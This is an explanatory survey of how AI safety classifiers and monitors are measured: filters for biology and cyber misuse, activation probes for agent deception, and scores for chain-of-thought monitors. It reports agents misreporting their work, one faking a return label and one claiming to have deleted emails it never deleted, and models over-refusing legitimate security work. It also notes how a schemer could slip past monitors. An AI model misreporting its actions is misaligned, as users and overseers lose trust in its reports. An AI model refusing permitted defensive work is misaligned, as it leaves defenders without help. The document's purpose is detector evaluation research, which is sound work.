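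The classifiers' target had also changed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it could not yet separate dangerous research from ordinary questions reliably enough. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered the system, though it stopped doing so within days. That flag is correct if the target is any biology question, but it is a false alarm if the target is help with a weapon. A precision figure for Fable 5 would therefore mean little without a stated definition of the target.

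Anthropic made these alarms less disruptive by having a weaker model answer flagged requests instead of refusing them. In August 2026 it reported that a retrained classifier had cut switches to the weaker model on biology-related requests by about 85% in its testing. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, says the model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Its cybersecurity classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. None of these documents updates the 0.05% figure for weapons misuse alone.

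False alarms can also cost some users money. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier stops before the model has produced any output, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks. A biologist whose harmless request is stopped this way is therefore charged for it, though Anthropic says that biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates.

Researchers with a legitimate need can apply for access without the usual filters. By February 2026, one large life-sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them, not counting government customers with security clearances. Exemptions remove from the filtered traffic some of the harmless requests that are hardest to classify. They also leave Anthropic dependent on its vetting and on exempt users keeping their credentials safe.

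## Google's probes for cyber misuse in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained activation probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. Anthropic's 0.05% is an average over all its traffic, but Kramár and colleagues published separate error rates for several kinds of traffic. They measured their error rates on test sets, and the results don't come from the probes that Google runs on live traffic.

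Cyber misuse is hard to detect because people defending a network ask many of the same questions as people breaking into one, and both can sound like programmers who want help with code.

### Four kinds of harmless traffic

The harmless test prompts come in four sets:

- **Ordinary prompts** are about 33,000 short coding requests that have nothing to do with attacks.
- **Security questions** are short, legitimate requests that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked or whether a piece of code has vulnerabilities. Security experts selected and labelled them.
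- **Security conversations** are artificial exchanges of several turns that develop like an attack but never become malicious.
- **Very long prompts** are coding requests with whole code repositories attached, averaging over 900,000 tokens.

The security questions and security conversations are hard negatives. There are also five sets of attacks. Short attacks are direct requests, such as how to perform an SQL injection (a way of inserting commands into a database query). Long attacks hide a harmful request among code repositories, and multi-turn attacks begin innocently and escalate. The researchers made the other two sets from the short attacks, applying known jailbreaks for one and having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the attacks as stories for the other.

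The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a prompted classifier, with the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments. A prompted classifier is a general language model that receives the user's prompt and instructions to judge it.

| Test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | |
| Ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Security questions | 6.71% | 14.09% |
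| Security conversations | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Very long prompts | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| *Attacks missed* | | |
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 20.65% |

At a single threshold, the probe's false-positive rate varies by a factor of 16 across datasets. The probe and Flash both miss 8.58% of short attacks, so their false alarms are easy to compare. Flash flags fewer than half as many ordinary prompts as the probe, but more than twice as many security questions. The probe flags short attacks at about 131 times the rate of ordinary prompts, but only 14 times the rate of security questions. For Flash, these likelihood ratios are 305 and 6.5.

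The rates for hard negatives are also the least certain. The paper doesn't give the sizes of these two sets, but the percentages fit 10 false alarms on 149 security questions and 7 on 61 conversations. If those counts are right, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 12% for the questions and from about 5% to 22% for the conversations.

### What a maximum does to long prompts

Another probe in the study flagged 1.12% of ordinary prompts and 82.14% of very long ones. It has 20 heads, each a separately learned rule that scores every token. The probe adds up each head's highest score in the prompt. This design keeps a single malicious sentence from being overlooked in a large amount of code, and the probe missed none of the long attacks.

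Its weakness is that each additional token gives the maximum another chance to rise, and it can never fall. Suppose each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would have a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm. For 900,000 tokens the chance would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000, or 59%. Real tokens are not independent and this probe adds several maxima together, so these figures are only illustrative, but longer harmless prompts are still more likely to cause false alarms. The researchers set the threshold on short prompts, so it did not account for length.

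Averaging over all tokens causes the opposite problem. If 100 malicious tokens score 8 each and 899,900 harmless ones score −4 each, the average is −3.999, almost the same as if every token were harmless.

| How the probe combines its token scores | Ordinary prompts flagged | Very long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Average weighted by learned importance | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
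| Sum of 20 maxima | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens (selected probe) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

The selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. One odd token therefore has less influence, but a short malicious passage can still raise the score. Training the weighted-average probe directly on long prompts also worked. It had an FPR of 1.17% on very long prompts and missed 1.34% of long attacks, but training took 22 times as much compute.

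An operator who tested only short prompts would have had little reason to avoid the probe with the 20 maxima. If very long prompts then made up 1% of traffic, the overall FPR would be 1.9% instead of 1.1%. The detector would be useless for users who paste in whole repositories.

### The overall rate depends on the traffic

The FPR of a live detector is an average of its rates on each kind of harmless traffic, weighted by how common each kind is:

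overall FPR = (share of kind 1 × FPR on kind 1) + (share of kind 2 × FPR on kind 2) + …

If traffic contains only ordinary prompts and short attacks, and one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, then a million prompts include 100 attacks. The selected probe catches about 91 of them. It also flags 0.7% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, or 6,999. Its precision is therefore 91 out of 7,090, or about 1.3%.

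If 1% of the harmless prompts are security questions, the overall FPR is 0.99 × 0.7% + 0.01 × 6.71%, or 0.76%. If 10% are security questions, it is 0.9 × 0.7% + 0.1 × 6.71%, or 1.30%. The probe and its threshold are the same in both cases.

| Security questions as a share of harmless prompts | Overall FPR, probe | Precision, probe | Overall FPR, Flash | Precision, Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70% | 1.3% | 0.30% | 3.0% |
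| 1% | 0.76% | 1.2% | 0.44% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1.30% | 0.70% | 1.68% | 0.54% |
| All | 6.71% | 0.14% | 14.09% | 0.06% |

The share of security questions in harmless traffic also determines which detector raises fewer false alarms. Flash raises fewer than the probe when that share is below about 5%, and more when it is above. Different detectors could therefore suit a consumer chatbot and a tool for security companies, even if the test results are the same.

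Security questions cause about 9% of the probe's false alarms when their share is 1%, and just over half when it is 10%. The base rate could also differ between these settings, but the table holds it fixed only to isolate the effect of the mix.

The TPR is likewise an average that depends on the mix of attacks. If every attacker rewrote requests as stories, the probe would catch 58% of attacks instead of 91%, and its precision on otherwise ordinary traffic would fall from 1.3% to 0.8%. A figure such as "90% TPR at 0.1% FPR" is therefore incomplete without a description of the attacks and harmless items used to measure it.

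### Fifty, five and two

Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates on separate validation data. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as 10 extra points of misses, or 25 extra points of false alarms on hard negatives.

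The Google researchers want to flag almost no ordinary prompts because attacks are very rare (the paper has "true negatives" instead of attacks, evidently a slip). They accept occasionally flagging a hard negative.

It would be easy to misread these weights as saying that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed attack. But they apply to rates, so they combine the cost of an error with how often the error can occur. In terms of Ulvila and Gaffney's cost formula, with F for the cost of a false alarm and M for the cost of a miss, the weights for ordinary prompts and misses imply

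((1 − π) × F) / (π × M) = 50 / 5 = 10

If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the weights imply that missing an attack is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio is about 100 if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and about 10,000 if one in 100,000 is. We can't tell from the weights alone which combination the researchers had in mind, because attacks that are rarer but worse to miss can give the same ratio of weights.

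The same reasoning applies to the weights of 50 and 2. If a false alarm is equally bad for every user, these weights suit traffic with 25 ordinary prompts for every security question, or about 4% security work. If the actual share is 10%, a false alarm on a security question counts only about a third as much as one on an ordinary prompt, and if it is 1%, four times as much.

In practice, the weight of 2 seems not to have influenced the thresholds, because the researchers had no validation set of hard negatives. It affects only the combined test error they use to rank the detectors.

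An earlier version of the study gave misses a weight of 1. With that weight, the same probe design flagged only 0.21% of ordinary prompts and 2.01% of security questions, but it missed 16.71% of short attacks and 69.61% of attacks rewritten as stories. Its precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would be 3.8%, three times as high as with the final weights. The researchers changed the weight because they found the miss rates too high. They were right to do so if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. On a million prompts with 100 short attacks, the final version would then do harm equal to about 15,600 false alarms, compared with 18,800 for the earlier one.

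Google also tested a cascade in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Flash. Deferring about 8% of cases gave a lower combined error than either detector alone, although an appendix puts the deferred share at about 3%. The error bars are wide and most overlap, so this ranking could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the cascade helps people who do security work, because the paper gives only its combined error, and Flash alone flags about twice as many harmless security questions as the probe does.

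### Defenders whose requests look like attacks

In a month, a programmer who sends 400 ordinary prompts could expect about three flags from the selected probe, while a security analyst who sends 400 security questions could expect about 27. Counting flags per account would therefore pick out the analyst as well as attackers.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt was legitimate, so every refusal was a false alarm. Three models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, but the rate was zero for analysing logs, 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for hardening systems against attack.

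The models refused 21.8% of prompts that said the work was authorised and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed that wording from the first group, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the wording seems to have caused most of the difference. The refusals came from the models themselves, not a separate detector, and the count includes vague answers that avoided useful detail. All three models date from 2024.

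More recent systems have drawn similar complaints. After the launch of Claude Fable 5, a researcher at IBM's X-Force security team wrote that it refused even to read a security-related blog post (Bai, *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi*, 2026). By November, cybersecurity blocks were about 60% lower with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust, and if they are, most of the blocks that disappeared were probably false alarms.

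Some of the problem comes from how developers train probes. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on five open models to tell harmful requests from a broad range of harmless ones, and the probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.996. Schwarz then tested them on 70 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair shared a topic, but one asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. At their original thresholds, the probes flagged at least 94% of the harmful requests, but also between 69% and 99% of the harmless ones. The same probes raised few false alarms on XSTest, a standard set of 250 difficult harmless prompts, so a low FPR on one set of hard negatives doesn't guarantee a low FPR on a harder set.

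The harmful request usually scored higher than its harmless partner, so the activations contained some of the relevant information. But a harmless request on one topic could score higher than a harmful one on another, and no single threshold separated harmful from harmless requests well. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs, the probes could make this distinction in the three models he tested.

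*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports a large improvement from a similar change. The probes look for prompt injections in the material an AI agent reads. With standard training data, they flagged a median of 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data reduced this to 11%. With a threshold set to flag 1% of normal material, the new probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agents.

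The new probes improved less on material unlike their training examples. They still flagged a third of harmless instructions meant for human readers, a category absent from their training data. In applications outside the training data, false alarms stayed low but detection varied between models. Google's probes were also trained on hard negatives, but the selected one still flags questions about security almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts.

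Researchers can at least show the problem by separately reporting hard negatives, meaning legitimate work that resembles an attack. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) does this with simulated computer logs. It notes that false positives in production usually come from such work, and it labels each kind, such as an engineer's emergency access during an outage, so that every false alarm has a known cause.

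Better training cannot supply information that the prompt lacks. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which could be routine testing or the start of a break-in. Because an attacker can lie about the purpose, the framework bases decisions on the technical content of requests. Potential harm is weighed against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users are likely to make such a request.

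Companies can also vet users, as Anthropic does before exempting them from its filters. Google released Gemini 4 Argon first to vetted defenders, without the usual guardrails, as Kovacs reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026). If vetting reduced security questions from 10% of the filtered traffic to 1%, the selected probe's overall FPR would fall from 1.30% to 0.76%. The probe would still flag 6.71% of security questions from unvetted defenders, such as students or volunteers who maintain free software.

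## Probes for deception in AI agents

Google's probes classify users' requests, but researchers also train probes to classify what an AI system tells its user. Probes of this second kind matter especially for agents, because someone who delegates a task often sees only the agent's report and not the steps behind it.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to forward the return label for a cabinet to the user's friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One model told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second model scored higher on task completion.

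### Pressure, reports and labels

The AgentDecept benchmark has 477 variants of 257 tasks in simulated email, shopping, payment and music apps. Each variant adds pressure that conflicts with the user's request. In 190 variants the pressure is an order from someone in authority, and in 123 it is a broken tool or file. The others involve limits on how much the agent can check, a user's mistaken premise, a sponsor's product or a threat to the agent's future use. The agent can always report honestly, and every variant has a counterpart without the pressure.

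An auditor, the model Gemini 3.8 Flash, labels each run in three steps:

1. It extracts exact quotations showing what the agent claimed, what the tools returned and what the agent disclosed, and notes the turn each came from.
2. In a separate call, it sees only these extracts and decides whether a report misled the user about something important without a later correction.
3. It repeats both steps twice more, and at least two of the three verdicts must agree.

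The auditor distinguishes falsification (a claim that the record contradicts), concealment (leaving out an important fact the agent knew) and equivocation (evasive wording about a problem the agent knew about). For concealment and equivocation, the auditor must show that the agent had the information before it wrote the report. An honestly reported failure does not count as deception, and the label does not imply intent.

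Across nine models, the auditor judged 424 of 4,080 runs (10.4%) deceptive. The rate was zero for Claude Opus 5, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of queries and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads.

Outsiders cannot read the activations of closed models such as Gemini. Zhang and colleagues therefore replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and recorded its activations on the agent's words. They trained one linear probe for each type of deception and scored each run by its highest token score. Real examples of concealment and equivocation were scarce, so they added dialogues that Gemini 3.8 Flash had written from 12 templates.

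These probes use the activations of a model reading the report, not those of the model that wrote it. They can detect a contradiction between the report and an earlier tool result, but not an intention that left no trace in the transcript.

### How a high AUROC fits with a low detection rate

Zhang and colleagues tested the probes on runs by Gemini models. The falsification probe had 37 deceptive runs to find among 332. The combined detector, which raises an alarm if any of the three probes does, had 39 to find.

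| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 2% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification probe | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Combined detector | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

An AUROC of 0.979 sounds close to perfect, yet at a 1% FPR the probe misses four deceptive runs in five. A sketch of the two score distributions shows how both can be true. Suppose 1,000 harmless and 1,000 deceptive items fall into four bands that match the falsification probe's published rates:

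| Score | Harmless items | Deceptive items |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 10 | 189 |
| High | 10 | 379 |
| Fairly high | 30 | 432 |
| Low | 950 | 0 |

If we pick one harmless and one deceptive item at random, there is a 95% chance that the harmless item has a low score, in which case the deceptive item is certain to score higher. If each pair in the same band counts as half, the deceptive item scores higher in 97.8% of pairs, which is almost exactly the published AUROC. But an operator who can tolerate only 10 false alarms has to set the threshold at the bottom of the top band, and would miss the 811 deceptive items that score below it.

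No one could have predicted this from the AUROC alone. If both sets of scores followed normal distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 0.979 would correspond to a TPR of about 71% at a 1% FPR. The real probe does much worse because a few items labeled harmless score as high as most of the lies. Some of these may be lies the auditor missed, a problem Tittelfitz studied in fraud data.

The combined detector does worse than the falsification probe alone. At a 2% FPR, it catches 14 of 39 deceptive runs, while the single probe catches 21 of 37. There were only two more deceptive runs for the extra probes to catch, but each probe adds false alarms, so all three thresholds presumably have to be stricter to keep the total at 2%.

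All these rates are rough because there were so few deceptive runs. The 18.9% is 7 runs out of 37, which is consistent with a true rate of about 9% to 34%.

### From turns to whole runs

This test measures TPRs per run but FPRs per turn. Runs in AgentDecept average 16 turns, and each turn is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless turn had an independent 1% chance of a flag, the chance of at least one flag in a harmless 16-turn run would be 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. Of these harmless runs, 13.8% (16 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁵) would have exactly one flag, so requiring two flags before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms to about 1% of runs.

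| FPR per turn | Harmless runs with at least one flag | Harmless runs with at least two flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 27.6% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 56.0% | 18.9% |

On these assumptions, the falsification probe at its 1% setting would flag 18.9% of deceptive runs and 14.9% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. If 10 runs in 10,000 were deceptive, an operator would get about two true alarms and 1,480 false ones.

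However, turns in the same run are not independent. They share a task and a writing style, and the model processes each turn with the earlier ones in its context, so whatever makes one harmless turn look suspicious is likely to affect the next. Fewer than 15% of harmless runs then have a flag, but those that do often have several. In the extreme case where every turn of a flagged run is flagged, 1% of harmless runs cause an alarm whether the rule requires one flag or two.

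The published AUROC suggests that false flags are concentrated in a small share of harmless runs. This estimate assumes that the AUROC compares whole runs, as the counts of deceptive and harmless runs imply, and that the harmless turns used to set the threshold came from similar runs. At the 1% setting, the probe misses 81.1% of deceptive runs, and any harmless run it flags must have scored higher than all of those. An AUROC of 0.979 means that harmless runs outscore deceptive ones in only 2.1% of pairs, so at most 2.1 / 0.811, or 2.6%, of harmless runs can be flagged. A 1% rate over 16 turns gives an average of 0.16 flags per run, so the flagged runs would average at least six flags each.

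The operator would then get at most about 260 false alarms in 10,000 runs instead of 1,480. But the two-flag rule would remove few of these false alarms, because most harmless runs with one flag would have a second. The rule could also miss deception that a single flag would have caught, since an agent may mislead the user only once, in its final report.

Confusing per-token and per-reply FPRs can also distort a published TPR. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their well-known deception probe had a TPR of 96% at a 1% FPR on role-playing scenarios. Their paper described the FPR as a rate per reply, but their released code set the threshold so that 1% of all tokens in the harmless replies scored above it. When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-implemented the probe in *Did you lie?* and set the threshold for 1% of replies, the TPR fell to 73.2%.

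### One threshold for a whole sequence

An operator can avoid the independence assumption by treating each run as one item from the start. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set a single threshold that limits the chance of any false alarm in a harmless sequence, however many steps it has. In terms of suspicion scores, their simplest version works like this:

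1. Collect n harmless sequences and record the most suspicious score in each.
2. For a possible threshold, count the sequences k whose recorded score is above it.
3. Choose the lowest threshold for which (k + 1) / (n + 1) is no higher than the tolerated false-alarm rate.

With 999 harmless runs and a tolerance of 1%, k can be at most 9. The turns within a run can be related to any degree, because each run contributes only one score. The average false-alarm rate over many repetitions of this procedure is then at most 1%, although a particular set of calibration runs may give a threshold that is somewhat too low.

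A stronger guarantee takes more data. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) also uses the highest score in each harmless run, but requires the limit to hold with a chosen level of confidence. A 1% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 299 harmless runs, close to the 300 given by the rule of three, so the 295 in the falsification test would be slightly too few. A 0.1% limit at the same confidence takes at least 2,995.

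Both guarantees assume that the calibration runs resemble the runs being monitored, and both hold only on average across runs. A long run has more chances to cross a fixed threshold, just as a very long prompt did with Google's 20-maxima probe, so users with long tasks may get far more than their share of false alarms.

A limit on false alarms does not ensure that a monitor catches anything, since a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. Schirmer and colleagues found that detection depended heavily on the underlying score. Their monitors caught nearly all the harmful replies in a dataset for which the scoring model had been trained, but under 80% in a set of red-team conversations scored by a general safety model. One of their experiments used false-alarm tolerances from 5% to 50%, which would produce too many false alarms for anyone looking for rare events.

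### Lies made to order

Measuring a detector's true-positive rate requires known positive cases, and there is no collection of known cases of scheming. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider this the main obstacle to progress on such detectors. They want examples of strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player's bluff is strategic because it depends on what the opponent will believe, unlike a stick insect's camouflage or an opossum's reflex of playing dead.

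Gemini's false claim to have deleted the emails could be an attempt to fool the user, or it could come from a habit of ending tasks with a report of success. Researchers could test this by varying what the user already knows and seeing whether the report changes. The AgentDecept labels don't distinguish between the two explanations and aren't meant to. The probe's 56.8% is therefore a detection rate for misleading reports, and its detection rate for scheming could be much higher or lower. A capable schemer would presumably avoid claims that its own tool log contradicts, which are the claims the auditor looks for.

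Collecting cases from ordinary use is difficult. Smith and colleagues pointed out that a false statement has even more innocent explanations in real situations, and they thought it quite possible that the models of late 2025 did not deceive strategically in natural settings at all.

Researchers therefore stage the behaviour. *SchemeArena* (2026), for example, puts agents in invented scenarios where another model makes up the tools' replies. Other researchers tell a model to lie, but it may not comply. In one dataset described in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), the model didn't lie in 29% to 41% of the cases where it was supposed to. If a researcher left those cases labelled as lies, even a perfect detector would appear to have a TPR of 59% to 71%.

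Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained 13 models to hide something. One was trained to treat its user as a woman, and it uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers checked that the hidden beliefs appeared in the models' written reasoning. They then compared four detectors on these models and on models that were only prompted to lie. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of its TPR and the share of honest answers it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.5. A judge model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had selected for beliefs that showed up there. The table gives the median scores of the other three detectors.

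| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that the TPR is only four percentage points above the FPR. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's AUROC fell less sharply, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe failed partly because its threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set to flag 1% of ordinary replies, no longer suited the data. On prompted lies, all these detectors did better with more capable models, but nobody knows whether that trend extends to lies a model learned in training.

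The base rate is just as uncertain as the TPR. The deception rates in AgentDecept, from zero to 24.8%, come from tasks designed to tempt the agent, and they vary with how the task is staged. Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user after receiving an order at the start. When they moved the order to turn 2, the model deceived the user in only 12 of 23 runs. Some of that drop would probably have occurred on any rerun, because they had picked tasks where it had deceived before. These figures are poor evidence of how often agents scheme in ordinary work, so nobody can calculate the precision of a scheming detector.

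### One probe does not fit every lie

Using the TPR on staged lies to estimate the TPR on scheming would be more reasonable if all deception looked alike inside a model. There is some evidence that it does. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000. Its probes also transferred between model families, and between role-played lies and a bluffing game. But the researchers had asked for all of these lies, so the results may reflect only what requested lies have in common.

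Results vary much more across different kinds of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested the standard Goldowsky-Dill method on ten datasets. The AUROC ranged from 0.374, worse than guessing, to 0.984, with a mean of 0.689. The best single alternative raised the mean to 0.721. Choosing the best of 16 specialised probes for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797.

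They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. That works if the operator knows what to expect. An operator who doesn't would have to run several probes at once and accept the false alarms of each. Sixteen independent probes, each with an FPR of 1%, would together flag 15% of harmless items, although the real figure would be lower because many of the 16 probes gave similar scores.

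A probe's performance depends even on whether it was trained on instructed or spontaneous lies. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, either instructed Llama 3.1 70B to deceive or only gave it a reason to. A probe trained on spontaneous lies detected other spontaneous lies with an AUROC of 0.981, compared with 0.918 for one trained on instructed lies. When the probes also had to identify the type of lie, those trained on instructed lies recognised only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications.

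A change of data can have a large effect on false alarms even when the drop in AUROC looks tolerable, such as from 0.981 to 0.918. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) use lie detectors to decide which replies need closer review during training. A detector trained on data that matched the task caught 90% of lies while flagging under 3% of truthful replies, except in the smallest models. A detector trained on a different dataset of lies flagged more than 30% of truthful replies from Qwen models when set to catch the same share of lies. In another test, at the settings that caught the most lies, a detector trained on text from other models flagged more than half of the truthful replies written by an 8-billion-parameter model.

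### Actors and liars

Role-play is a problem for both the labels and the probes. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark. In the scenario, the model guards a secret facility and the President asks it about a security breach. The model assured the President that the documents were safe, but it wrote stage directions for its character, such as "I snap to attention". MASK would count this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, because it may have been speaking false lines in character, as an actor does.

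von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, take the opposite approach. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant, because a user can be misled whatever the reason for the falsehood. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and asked whether probes could distinguish the characters' false answers from the assistant's true ones.

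Many probes could distinguish true answers from false ones when each came with its own prompt. But a probe can pass that test by recognising the flat-earther prompt without detecting the falsehood. The researchers therefore also placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data for the probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt |
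|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Paired true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 |

An AUROC of 0.328 means that the probe usually rated the true answer as more deceptive than the false one. Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that many probes had learned to detect disobedience, because a model trained to be honest breaks a rule when it lies. A model playing a flat-earther also breaks a rule when it says the Earth is round. To test this explanation, they wrote questions where the right answer was in the wrong kind of brackets and the wrong answer followed the formatting instruction. All the earlier probes scored below chance except one, which tended to give reversed scores in other tests.

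Whether the role-play result counts as a failure depends on what the operator is looking for. An operator worried about false medical advice would want the probe to flag the medieval physician's answer. Flagging a novelist's villain is a false alarm if the operator is looking for scheming, and Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In either case, it is wrong to flag a true answer merely because it is out of character.

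The new probe still worked because its training data included questions where the model had been told to answer incorrectly, so the model could not both obey and tell the truth. However, its AUROC of 0.976 is nearly the same as the AgentDecept falsification probe's, and that probe missed four deceptive runs in five at a 1% FPR per turn. The new probe may also fail in ways that nobody has tested. On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar ones, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

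## Chain-of-thought monitors and the scores used to rate them

A chain-of-thought monitor needs only a model's written reasoning, not its activations. The judge model that did best in Cooney and colleagues' tests on trained lies is one example. Researchers often rate such monitors with g-mean², which combines the TPR and the FPR into one score. Recent papers take this metric from a 2025 study by Guan and colleagues. A monitor can score high on it even if almost all of its alarms are false.

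### One number for two error rates

Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, give the score in its simple form:

g-mean² = TPR × (1 − FPR)

The second factor is the true-negative rate, the share of harmless items that the monitor does not flag. The geometric mean of the two rates is the square root of their product, so its square is the product itself. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and in this respect the score is an improvement on accuracy.

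The next table compares two imaginary monitors that each read a million transcripts, of which 100 contain misbehaviour (a base rate of 1 in 10,000).

| | Sensitive monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 95% | 60% |
| FPR | 5% | 0.01% |
| g-mean² | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| True alarms | 95 | 60 |
| False alarms | 49,995 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.19% | 37.5% |

The sensitive monitor scores much higher, but only about one in 500 of its alarms is true. The score hardly reflects this because the FPR enters it only through 1 − FPR. Cutting the sensitive monitor's FPR a hundredfold, from 5% to 0.05%, would raise its score from 0.90 to 0.95 and its precision from 0.19% to 16%.

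The sensitive monitor catches 35 more cases than the strict one but raises about 49,900 more false alarms. By Ulvila and Gaffney's reasoning, it is the better choice if a miss is more than about 1,400 times as bad as a false alarm. G-mean² can't show which monitor is better, because it includes neither the base rate nor how bad each kind of error is.

### Experiments with a planted cue

Some experiments add a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that most doctors would choose answer D, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the cue influenced the answer. The difficulty is that the model might have chosen D anyway, so nobody knows which individual answers the cue caused. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, set out the version of the score that deals with this:

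1. Run the question many times with and without the cue, and subtract the share of D answers without it from the share with it.
2. Divide this difference by the share of D answers with the cue. The result, R, is the smallest fraction of those answers that the cue can have caused.
3. Divide the share of D answers that the monitor flags by R, and cap the result at 1. This is the adjusted TPR.
4. Measure the true-negative rate twice, once on runs without the cue and once on runs where the model saw the cue but did not answer D.
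5. Multiply the adjusted TPR by the geometric mean of the two true-negative rates.

Suppose the model answers D in 20 of 100 runs without the cue and in 50 of 100 with it. The difference is 0.30, and R is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. If the monitor flags 24 of those 50 answers, or 48%, the adjusted TPR is 0.48 / 0.6, or 0.8. With true-negative rates of 98% without the cue and 72% with it, the geometric mean is 0.84 and the score is 0.67.

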